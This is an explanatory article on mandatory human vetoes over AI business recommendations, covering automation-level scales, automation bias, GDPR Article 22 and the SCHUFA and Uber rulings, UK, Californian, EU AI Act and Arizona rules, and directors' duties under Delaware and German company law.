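# Mandatory human vetoes over AI business recommendations

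## What is a human veto over an AI recommendation?

A human veto over an AI recommendation is a person's power to stop an action that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has proposed, before it takes effect and without needing anyone else's consent. Companies use these systems to recommend whom to hire, which loans to grant, what to charge, which suppliers to keep and where to invest, and some let the systems carry out the decisions too. The veto is mandatory when company rules require someone to hold this power over every recommendation above a set level of AI authority, which is how much of the decision the system handles. The rules name this person, who is called the reviewer.

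The matter has become more pressing with AI agents, programs that plan a multi-step task and carry it out through other software, such as databases and payment systems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot's bad advice usually does harm when somebody acts on it, whereas an agent can do the harm directly. It cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from mid-2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

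### One decision from start to finish

An imaginary chain of 100 shops uses an AI system that gathers each shop's sales, rent and wage costs, forecasts the next three years, ranks the shops and recommends closing 20 of them. Before anything happens to the shops, the list goes to the operations director, who is the reviewer. If she lets it through, execution begins, and the company gives notice to landlords, tells the staff and moves the stock. Months later, the manager of a closed shop may appeal, perhaps arguing that the forecast left out a housing estate being built nearby.

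The veto is used after the AI makes a recommendation and before anyone carries it out, and it can only block the recommendation. When the director blocks a closure, the shop stays open, and she does not have to propose an alternative or persuade a colleague.

An approval requirement is stricter than a veto. A recommendation takes effect only if a reviewer approves it, so if an AI recommends closing some shops and the reviewer never reads the list, the shops stay open. An approval requirement includes a veto, because the reviewer can refuse. But a company can grant a veto without requiring approval, and then a recommendation may take effect without anyone having read it.

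In an override, the director blocks the system's decision and replaces it with her own, for instance by keeping the shop and cutting its opening hours. Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that people must keep the ability to reject or alter AI outputs in crucial choices. A company can easily grant the power to reject without the power to alter.

An appeal comes after the decision, usually from someone it affects, and may come too late. For example, a landlord who has found a new tenant will not take the old one back. An emergency stop halts the whole system, so a director who uses it to block one closure out of 20 may also stop the software from reordering stock. Staufer and colleagues record approval requirements and emergency stops separately for each of the 30 agents in their index. The usual umbrella term, "human oversight", does not distinguish between these mechanisms.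 Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use it for any mechanism by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does.

Any of these powers can also be granted formally but have no effect. In Liu and Xu's example of a diagnostic tool, a physician who disputes the tool's conclusion must be able to change the result, and the system must then use the changed result. They argue that a design that keeps her choice from taking effect defeats human control. Similarly, the director's veto over shop closures is binding if the company's rules and software both stop a closure she has blocked, and nominal if her objection is logged but the notices go out anyway.

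### Ten levels of automation

Engineers were grading the division of labour between people and computers long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles that people steer from a distance, and their work gave rise to a ten-level scale that researchers still use. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, sets it out in a shorter wording that Sheridan published in 1992. In paraphrase:

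1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and must then inform the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it determines that it should.
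10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most here. At both levels the computer makes the same suggestion to the same person, who has the same power to refuse it, and only the default differs. If the computer suggests closing 20 shops and the director does nothing, the shops stay open at level 5 and close at level 6. The company's rules have to settle what her silence should mean. According to Inagaki, the person remains the final authority up to level 5 but may not be from level 6 upwards.

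Level 6 gives the reviewer less formal control than level 5, but it may not in practice. A director with three weeks to review 20 cases may exercise more control at level 6 than a clerk at level 5 who approves hundreds of requests a day. Still, at level 6 the computer's choice goes ahead without anyone's approval unless the reviewer finds a reason to object before the time runs out.

Designers accept this because level 6 is faster. Inagaki describes a computer simulation he ran with two colleagues, which tested the emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the procedure, and level 7 put the least mental load on the operators. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, most of the reasons for preferring automation that acts only with explicit consent concerned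 control. High time pressure, heavy workload and less critical tasks shifted the pilots' preference towards automation that can start an action by itself. A company that makes thousands of small pricing decisions a day is under similar pressure, unlike one that closes 20 shops a year.

A single number also doesn't show how automation differs between the parts of a task. Inagaki recounts that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers should choose a level separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A committee of the US National Research Council reasoned this way about air traffic control and concluded that computers could and should do much of the gathering and analysis, while human controllers should go on making most of the decisions. Similarly, a human at the shop chain can veto a closure, but the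 system may have gathered and analysed the figures with no human involvement.

### Two scales for AI agents

Two recent five-level scales adapt the idea to agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines each level by the role that remains for the user. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, defines its "Allowed Autonomy Levels", A1 to A5, by what an organisation permits an agent to do.

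| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Zheng and colleagues: what the company allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request | A1, "hands on": the agent performs a single task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares planning and work, and can take over at any time | A2, "instructions on": the agent advises, and people carry everything out |
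| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and executes | A3, "eyes on": the agent acts under supervision |
| 4 | Approver: responds when the agent is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action | A4, "mind on": people set goals and limits, but approve no individual action |
| 5 | Observer: reads the logs and holds only an emergency off-switch | A5, "mind off": people set policy, and the agent decides within it |

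Levels with the same number do not match across the two scales. Feng's level 4 requires a person to sign off on consequential actions, but A4 does not, even when the actions are irreversible. A company rule that required a veto "from level 4 upwards" would therefore mean different things on the two scales. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating companies' agents, uses a third scale, which puts an agent that prepares actions and waits for approval at level 2. Role names can also confuse readers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such measures, includes one scale on which the AI is the "consultant", whereas on Feng's scale the consultant is the user. A veto rule is safer if it describes the actions it covers and leaves out level numbers.

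Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Zheng and colleagues build their whole method on that separation, and describe two systems in use that show a capable system need not be given all the autonomy it can technically handle. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could pursue the goal unsupervised (A4), but the company holds it at A3 because an unchecked repair job can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment after installing it down a well.

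### Where a veto has work to do

At the lowest level of every scale, a person makes the decision and can ignore the advice, so a mandatory veto adds something only if one employee receives the advice and another can block it. The veto matters a great deal at the middle levels. At level 5 of the older scale it is part of the approval requirement, and at level 6 only a veto can stop the recommendation from being carried out. At A3, Zheng and colleagues let an agent act without explicit approval if people can reverse the action or limit the damage. A veto rule would have to let a person block any action that is hard to undo before the agent takes it.

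From level 7 up, the person cannot veto an action because they learn of it only afterwards, if at all. Feng's observer can only switch the agent off. A company that requires a human veto over shop closures therefore rules out levels 7 to 10 for those decisions, however good the system becomes.

The shop chain could give its system one of three levels of authority. At the lowest level, the system produces a table of forecasts for all 100 shops, and the director and her team choose which to close. At the middle level, the system picks 20 shops, drafts notices to their landlords and gives the director a one-page summary of each shop. It sends the notices after ten working days unless she vetoes them. At the highest level, the board has approved a policy of closing any shop with three years of forecast losses. The system sends notices on its own as cases arise, and the director reads about them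 at the end of the month.

### Why reviewers know less as the system does more

In the lowest setting, the director knows why the twentieth-weakest shop differs from the twenty-first because she has compared the shops herself, but in the middle setting she has never had to compare them. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that an operator's skill and grasp of the situation decline as the machine does more, leaving her least prepared when she must step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents.

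Agents also make review harder because they can produce plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues complain that designers let the system determine how its processing is presented, when reviewers need an independent view. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) adds that higher autonomy can leave less time to intervene and give one person a wider range of activity to supervise. People in monitoring roles also notice failures later and need time to work out what has been happening. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents' output exceeds what people can review. Repeated approval requests then make reviewers less careful until they approve by reflex, and this can continue for a long time before a failure reveals it.

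It is uncertain how much of this applies to boardrooms. Much of the research concerns operators of automated machinery and, more recently, programmers who supervise coding agents, and a director reviewing a plan to close shops has far more time than a pilot responding to a cockpit alarm. But the extra time helps only if the director can look at something besides the system's own summary. Zheng and colleagues favour an advisory role for the oilfield system partly because a human reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation before it does damage, but Mitchell and colleagues hold that checking outputs alone does not catch errors reliably.

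A human veto can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

Framing is the choice of which options to present to a decision-maker, in what order, in what words and with what defaults, and which facts to leave out. A summary that lists the savings from each closure but omits the possibility that the landlord might accept a lower rent frames the choice as either closing the shop or losing money.

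A mandatory veto raises two questions. The first is whether a company can make the veto binding, so that its rules and its software both stop a recommendation the reviewer has blocked. The second is whether the reviewer really decides, even with a binding veto. She may keep the formal authority while real authority, the effective control over what happens, lies with the system that chose the options, summarised the evidence and worded the case.

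## When does the law require a human who can change the decision?

No general law requires a company to let a person block an AI recommendation. The laws that come closest protect individuals, such as borrowers, job applicants, drivers and patients. A few require a person to take part in the decision. In Arizona, for example, a health insurer may not refuse certain claims until its medical director has reviewed them. Most impose duties only when no human takes part in the decision, so a company can avoid those duties by involving someone.

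A law that applies only when no human takes part in a decision encourages companies to appoint reviewers, but not to let them delay decisions. Courts and regulators have therefore had to decide how much a reviewer must do for her involvement to count.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the article lays down a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes the right.

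A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. It must then at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In practice that is usually an appeal rather than a veto, because the bank has already refused the loan by the time a human looks at the case.

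Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If having a clerk click "confirm" were enough to take a decision outside the article, any company could easily avoid it. European data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines last revised in 2018. As Metikoš (2023) summarises their position in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the Uber rulings discussed below, the human's involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so a nominal veto would not be enough.

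### When a score is already the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency at its centre. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to meet future obligations, such as repaying a loan, and passes the scores to banks and other clients. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

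The CJEU held that the score could still fall under Article 22. The article applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. No one disputed that scoring is profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, so the court treated the processing as automated. The third condition was met because the German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. The score therefore played a "determining role", and calculating it was itself the automated decision. The ruling applies where a third party "draws strongly" on the score to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

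The judges worried about a gap in protection. If scoring only counted as preparation for a decision, the agency would not owe the borrower an explanation. The bank could not give one either, because it generally does not know how the agency arrived at the score.

This reasoning counts against a company that relies on a nominal veto. The court looked at what normally happened to applicants with low scores. Someone at the bank may well have had the right to lend to OQ despite her score, but the court did not examine what that person did or was allowed to do. The court's adviser, Advocate General Pikamäe, had been blunter in his earlier opinion. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) quotes his view that the score tends to predetermine the bank's decision, which leaves the bank's own step with a "purely formal character".

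It is less clear how far the ruling applies within a single company. The CJEU based its argument about the gap on a situation involving a borrower, a lender and an outside agency. A retailer that scores job applicants with its own software holds the information and can explain the result, so that gap does not arise. Hamburg's data protection commissioner nevertheless saw wider consequences. On the day of the judgment, the commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that do the preparatory work for a decision, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

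A high rate of agreement also doesn't show whether reviewers are using their own judgment. A loan officer who follows the score in 98 cases out of 100 may be deferring to it, or she may have checked each file and found that the score was usually right. The CJEU did not have to decide between these explanations, because it was asking how strongly the score affected the borrower. A company that defends its reviewers in court does have to distinguish them, as Uber had to.

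### The Uber ruling

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases, which later accounts sometimes treat as one. According to the trade news site TaxiPoint, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to dismiss them for alleged fraud, six drivers complained that Uber had refused them access to their personal data, and three made the same complaint about a rival company, Ola. The dismissal judgment, which Biber cites as ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793, is the one about human reviewers. The data-access judgments dealt with other automated processes, such as matching drivers with passengers and calculating fares.

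*Uber judgment*, a commentary by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, sets out how Uber described its procedure. Software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. One sign, according to Biber, was a driver cancelling many rides within a short time. Internal protocols then required two members of Uber's risk team to analyse the software's output along with other facts and circumstances, and to confirm or rule out fraud. Both had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, as the Dutch law firm De Clercq notes in its discussion of the earlier trial.

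On paper, this is an approval requirement with two reviewers, either of whom can stop the deactivation. In 2021, the district court that first heard the case accepted Uber's explanation and ruled that there had been meaningful human intervention.

The appeal court reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. It began with Uber's privacy statement, which told users that the company made automated decisions to deactivate people it had identified as fraudulent. The messages to these three drivers were vague and described no specific conduct. Uber did not explain how its reviewers had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether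 to make the block permanent. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The remaining driver lost. Uber had told him what it accused him of, and nobody disputed that it had interviewed him before deactivating his account. The court found it plausible that a human had really intervened in his case, although the software and formal procedure were the same for all four drivers.

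The two courts differed mainly over evidence. The district court relied on a description of the procedure, while the appeal court wanted signs that the procedure had made a difference to these particular drivers. Jacob Turner, a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, writes for his chambers, Fountain Court, that the judges rejected Uber's attempt to rely on "humans in the loop". That is correct but incomplete. They rejected it because Uber had not proved its point, and they did not hold that two reviewers can never be enough or that a company must interview everyone. Notes written by the reviewers at the time might have helped, as might a list of drivers whom the software had flagged and the reviewers had cleared.

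The finding also determined who could demand an explanation. The Amsterdam court ordered Uber to tell the three successful drivers which factors it had considered and how much weight each generally carried. But it limited this right to solely automated decisions, so the driver who had been interviewed could not claim it. Under this reading, a company that adds a real reviewer gives its drivers a better process but owes them less information. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can be crucial to a decision even when a human makes the final choice, and that the person affected then needs an explanation just as much. He prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for such information although the decision was not fully automated.

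In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a separate case, which began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers and covers 2018 to 2022. CNIL, the French regulator, cooperated in the investigation. Its announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), says no human intervened when Uber blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, or temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. In the 2023 judgment, by contrast, the court found the human review inadequate. The Dutch authority's deputy chair said a human should have looked at the decisions first, according to Ravia and Hammer's *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (2026).

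Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that it would appeal, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber also argued that the fine was disproportionate because low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

### The British test

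The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended its own version. Under the rules in force since February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The UK restricts such decisions less than the EU does. A British company may automate most significant decisions about people, as long as it tells them, lets them put their case and contest the result, and gives them access to a human on request. Tighter limits apply when the system uses especially sensitive data, such as health records.

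The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains what "meaningful" requires in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The ICO published this text as draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May, so the final wording may differ. The draft asks five things of the human involved. She should:

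- review the decision at a point where she can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A human reviewer should check every decision about a person. Suppose a shop chain's software recommends rejecting 480 job applicants and a recruiter opens 48 of the files. The ICO would treat the other 432 rejections as solely automated, because spot checks count only for the cases someone checks. This is true even if a human designed the system or typed in the data. The company should also keep a record of what the reviewer did, the kind of evidence Uber lacked.

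Two of the ICO's examples show the difference between meaningful human involvement and a solely automated decision. In one, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The manager's involvement is meaningful, even though an automatic flag started the case. In the other, a bank's software decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and a human looks at the case only if the customer complains. That decision is solely automated because any human review happens after it has taken effect.

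A company might also argue that a human made the decision in advance by setting a rule. The ICO accepts this argument for simple rules, such as a shop deciding which payment cards to take and letting its tills reject the rest. It rejects the argument for a lettings platform whose system analyses a person's rental history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour and then allows or prevents a lease, because that system evaluates the person. By the same logic, a manager who tells software to reject every applicant below a certain score has not taken part in each rejection if the software works out the score.

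Employers seem to misjudge where this boundary lies. The ICO gathered information from more than 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026 for a report on automated recruitment. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the main finding was that many employers said their tools merely supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that the tools were often in effect deciding, without meaningful human involvement. These employers may therefore owe candidates safeguards that they do not provide. Because the employers took part voluntarily, they may well be more careful than average, so the problem could be worse elsewhere.

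### California's three conditions

California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or health care. "Substantially" means that the business uses the technology's output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

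If nobody meets these conditions, the business may still use the system, but it must assess the risks, notify people beforehand, let them opt out and give them access to information about how it used the technology. Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to meet the notice, opt-out and access duties.

An earlier draft would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. Critics told the California Privacy Protection Agency that the narrower wording would let companies avoid the rules with a bare minimum of human involvement. Some said employers in New York City had done this to get around a law on automated hiring tools. One critic asked for an explicit requirement that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that the duty to analyse the output already includes devoting the necessary time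 and resources to it, and that a business cannot exempt itself from the rules by self-certifying.

Business groups had the opposite complaint. They feared that a reviewer could never review all the "relevant" information, and proposed requiring only that she be equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, without checking each one. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that she need not review everything, but it left the wording unchanged.

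### Why a veto may not be enough

The British and Californian tests both depend on whether the human can *change* the decision, and being able to block a recommendation is not always enough. Suppose a lender's system recommends a loan at 14% interest when the applicant's record would justify 9%. If the reviewer can only block the offer, the applicant gets no loan. To correct the error, she needs the power to override the recommendation. Blocking is enough when there are only two possible outcomes, as when a recruiter blocks a rejection and the candidate goes through to an interview.

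Some vetoes lapse after a deadline, as at level 6 of the older automation scale. If a recommendation then takes effect unread, nobody has been meaningfully involved in the decision under the ICO's draft, even if a reviewer had the authority to reject it. A British company that wants to stay outside the rules on automated decisions therefore needs something close to an approval requirement for significant decisions about individuals.

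Neither test depends on how often reviewers disagree with the system. A reviewer with good training, full authority and plenty of time could approve every recommendation for a year and still pass. The legal texts are largely based on the assumption that such reviewers can catch errors, but experiments are needed to find out whether they actually do.

### Laws that require a person

The EU's AI Act takes a more direct approach. It classes certain systems as high-risk, including those that companies use to recruit staff, decide on promotions and dismissals, or assess individuals' creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to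 stop the system. Article 26 requires companies that use the systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties require a human reviewer, so a company cannot escape them by adding one. But the articles mostly require that someone be able to step in, without requiring her to check every output before it takes effect. The main exception is for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Article 14 generally forbids the user of such a system to act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it.

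The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU rule for these decisions.

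Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, is much narrower but in one respect stricter. Before a health insurer denies a claim as not medically necessary, its medical director must review the denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which rules out simply adopting an AI system's conclusion. The requirement applies only to denials, so software can approve claims unaided. That makes sense if the aim is to protect patients, because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money but does not leave anyone untreated.

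| Law | Decisions it covers | What the human must be able to do | If no such human takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Those with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Change the decision, with the authority and competence to do so | The company may not take the decision, unless an exception applies |
| UK GDPR, as amended | Those with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Review each case in time and alter the outcome (draft ICO guidance) | The company usually may go ahead, but must inform people and let them contest the result |
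| California's privacy rules | Significant decisions on lending, housing, education, work and health care | Interpret and analyse the output, and change the decision | The business must assess risks and offer notice, an opt-out and access |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Uses of high-risk systems, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system | The company breaks the law, once the duties apply |
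| Arizona HB 2175 | Denials of health claims as not medically necessary | Judge the case independently | The insurer may not deny the claim |

### Business decisions outside these laws

All five laws protect individuals, but most business decisions are not about a particular person. When the shop chain's system recommends closing 20 shops, the staff may lose their jobs, but the system has not evaluated any of them, so these laws are unlikely to cover the closure itself. If the chain then asks the system which employees to dismiss and which to move to other shops, Article 22 and its British counterpart become relevant, as will the AI Act once its duties apply.

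Suppliers are mostly companies, which have no data protection rights. A haulage firm cannot invoke Article 22 if it loses a contract because an algorithm ranked it last, though a self-employed driver might be able to.

Pricing is harder to classify. A supermarket that lets software set one price for everybody is not making a decision about any individual. A price based on a customer's own data may be different, and the ICO lists dynamic pricing among the practices that can significantly affect people's choices. An increase that one customer barely notices can make a service unaffordable for another. The ICO advises companies that cannot reliably tell such customers apart to apply the safeguards to everyone. Pay can raise the same issue. The ICO's examples of solely automated decisions include a factory worker's pay rate for each shift, which an algorithm sets by predicting his productivity.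 In a claim brought in 2026, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaches Article 22 by automatically setting what drivers earn per trip and deciding who is offered which ride.

Strategic decisions, such as whether to enter a market, buy a competitor or close a factory, are even further outside the scope of these laws, although a mistake can put thousands of people out of work. A company that wants a human veto over AI recommendations on these decisions has to create one itself, within the general duties that company law places on its directors.

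## May a company's directors leave a decision to an AI?

Directors may let an AI system make many of a company's decisions, but in most countries they may not appoint it as a director, and they stay responsible for what it does. Three rules of company law set the limits. The board must manage the company or supervise the people who do. It may delegate work, but it must monitor how others do it. Directors may rely on advisers if they do so in good faith.

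None of these rules mentions a veto, and lawmakers wrote them with human managers and advisers in mind. Even so, the laws of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, and of Germany are enough to work out whether the rules require directors to keep a veto.

### Decisions the board cannot give away

The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires the board to manage the company's business or direct those who manage it, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Boards therefore normally delegate decisions such as the price of milk in a chain of shops to managers, and nothing in the section stops those managers from using software.

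Some powers are harder to pass on. Every director must be a human being (a "natural person"). The board may give most of its powers to a committee, but only directors may sit on it. In companies formed since July 1996, a committee cannot approve a matter that the statute requires shareholders to vote on, which includes most mergers. Since the board cannot leave such a merger to a committee of its own members, it presumably cannot leave one to an AI. A charter can move the board's powers elsewhere, but only to a "person or persons", which does not seem to include software.

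Delaware therefore has an approval requirement for such a merger, which cannot go ahead until the directors vote for it, whatever an AI system recommends. When the board delegates a decision, it presumably has to be able to take the power back, but it need not be able to block each use. The shop chain's directors could let a system reprice milk every morning and withdraw its authority after a bad month, even if they had no way to block each day's price.

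A single director does not normally hold a veto, because a majority at a meeting can outvote her. But a Delaware company's bylaws can require more than a majority, and its charter can give one director extra votes. The company could therefore create a veto over AI recommendations in its charter or bylaws.

Most European countries also keep final authority with human directors, according to *AI, Boardrooms and the Law* (2026), an overview by the law firm Freshfields. German stock corporations have two boards, one to manage the company and one to supervise it. The company's articles or the supervisory board must list kinds of transaction that need the supervisory board's consent. German law thus requires approval for some large decisions but lets each company choose most of them. The rule is the same whether the managers thought of a plan themselves or took it from an AI.

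### Watching what others decide

American lawyers call a board's duty of oversight a Caremark duty, after a 1996 Delaware ruling. According to *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), a guide for directors by the law firm Akin Gump, the board must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for monitoring the company and reporting to the board. Directors breach the duty if they set up no such system or consciously ignore the one they have. They are liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure".

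A breach counts as disloyalty rather than carelessness. This matters because a company's charter may free directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, according to the State of Delaware's guide to the law.

The duty is mainly to find out what is going on. The shop chain's board could probably meet it by reading monthly reports on a pricing system that acts without a human veto. But if the reports showed that the system was breaking the law, directors who let it continue would be at risk, so they need at least a way to switch it off.

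Akin Gump warns that companies are adopting AI so fast that even well-run ones may lack the minimum reporting the duty requires, and that inconsistent supervision at lower levels is not enough. The firm cites no case in which a court has held directors liable for failing to oversee an AI system, and it describes a high threshold for liability.

### Is an AI an adviser?

Directors cannot investigate everything themselves, so section 141(e) of the Delaware statute protects them when they rely in good faith on other people's work. They may rely on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on "any other person" whom the company has selected with reasonable care, on matters they reasonably believe are within that person's expertise.

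An AI system is not an officer, an employee or, on any ordinary reading, a person. Directors may still be protected when they rely on its work indirectly. If the shop chain's finance director uses a system to forecast each shop's losses, checks the results and presents them to the board, the board is relying on her. The board could also rely on a consultancy that ran the forecasts, because this provision uses the word "person", and the statute uses "natural person" where it means only human beings.

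It is less certain that section 141(e) protects directors in Delaware if the system sends its summary straight to them. They might argue that the summary is a company record, but no human expert has vouched for it. This may be the use of AI that the section protects least clearly, even though it makes directors most independent of management. Direct access is one of the better reasons for a board to use AI. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) points out that directors depend for information on the executives they are supposed to oversee, and that AI tools could let them check market data and old board papers for themselves.

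German lawyers start from the Federal Court of Justice's ISION ruling, which dealt with directors who consult human experts. Freshfields lists four principles that lawyers draw from it: careful selection, clear assignment, a plausibility review and an independent assessment. Some German-language scholars would treat AI output in much the same way. The shop chain's board would choose a system suited to retail forecasts, tell it exactly what to work out, compare the answer with what the directors know about the shops, and reach its own view.

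The second half of that list is harder with an AI. Directors can ask a human expert why she left out the housing estate next to a shop and judge her reply, but they may be unable to trace how a system reached its forecast. Freshfields thinks directors must be able to assess the system's results critically and reject them if necessary, though the system does not have to be fully explainable.

Of these rules, this one comes closest to a duty to keep a veto, because nobody can reject a result that has already taken effect. But it applies when the board itself decides with an AI's help, and it does not oblige the board to review every decision it has properly delegated.

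### When judges defer to the board

The business judgment rule usually protects directors from liability for a bad decision. A court will not replace their judgment with its own if they acted in good faith, with reasonable care and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. The rule protects a director who vetoes an AI recommendation as much as one who accepts it.

The business judgment rule also assumes that the directors exercised some judgment. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, argue that courts can justify deferring to directors only where AI tools inform the board's judgment and do not replace it. Otherwise, they write, the rule risks protecting "abdication". They compare an AI system to a human adviser with a conflict of interest. In a 2011 case about the sale of Del Monte Foods, a Delaware court faulted directors for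 relying on conflicted financial advisers without questioning them properly. A director could create a similar conflict by tuning a supplier-ranking model to favour a company in which he holds shares and presenting the ranking as neutral.

Montagnani and Passador want boards to be able to prove they engaged with the AI system, through records of their discussions, procedures for dealing with strange outputs and notes of when they disagreed with it. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it lacked similar evidence, though under a different law. But Montagnani and Passador are mostly predicting what company-law judges may come to expect. Delaware judges intervene only when directors have departed drastically from what a careful person would do, and a board that read the AI's summary, asked a few sensible questions and voted might well satisfy them.

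Freshfields, like Montagnani and Passador, expects that once AI analysis is standard in an industry, directors could also breach their duties by failing to use it. The board would then have to consider the analysis, but would not have to follow it.

### How much should stay human?

Scholars disagree about whether the law should keep these limits. *AI and Strategic Decisions* (Mozzarelli and Schneider, 2026) describes a group of enthusiasts, some of whom would accept AI directors. Much of company law exists to stop directors from favouring themselves, and the enthusiasts' main argument is that software would reduce this problem, perhaps enough to make independent directors unnecessary. Sceptics reply that whoever controls the software has the same conflicts of interest and can hide them in the code.

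Mozzarelli and Schneider divide decisions by how much discretion they involve. In a routine decision, such as a high-frequency trade, humans have already set the criteria, so a system can apply them and a supervisor can check whether it did so correctly. A strategic decision, such as a merger or the choice of a new director, has no agreed criteria. An algorithm may correctly identify the best candidate by every measure it has, yet recommend the wrong person because it overlooks whether she can work with the existing chair.

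They also doubt that the usual legal controls work on software, because the threat of liability, adjusted incentives and required debate among directors all presuppose human beings. They write that "the algorithm optimises, but the board weighs". The legal scholar Martin Petrin, whom they cite for the opposite view, expects programmers to eventually reproduce a board's combined knowledge, diversity and independence in a single system.

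They describe AI as confined to narrow tasks, but that part of their case is becoming outdated as general-purpose models improve. Their point about accountability doesn't depend on it, since a system that reasons well about mergers still has no money or board seat to lose.

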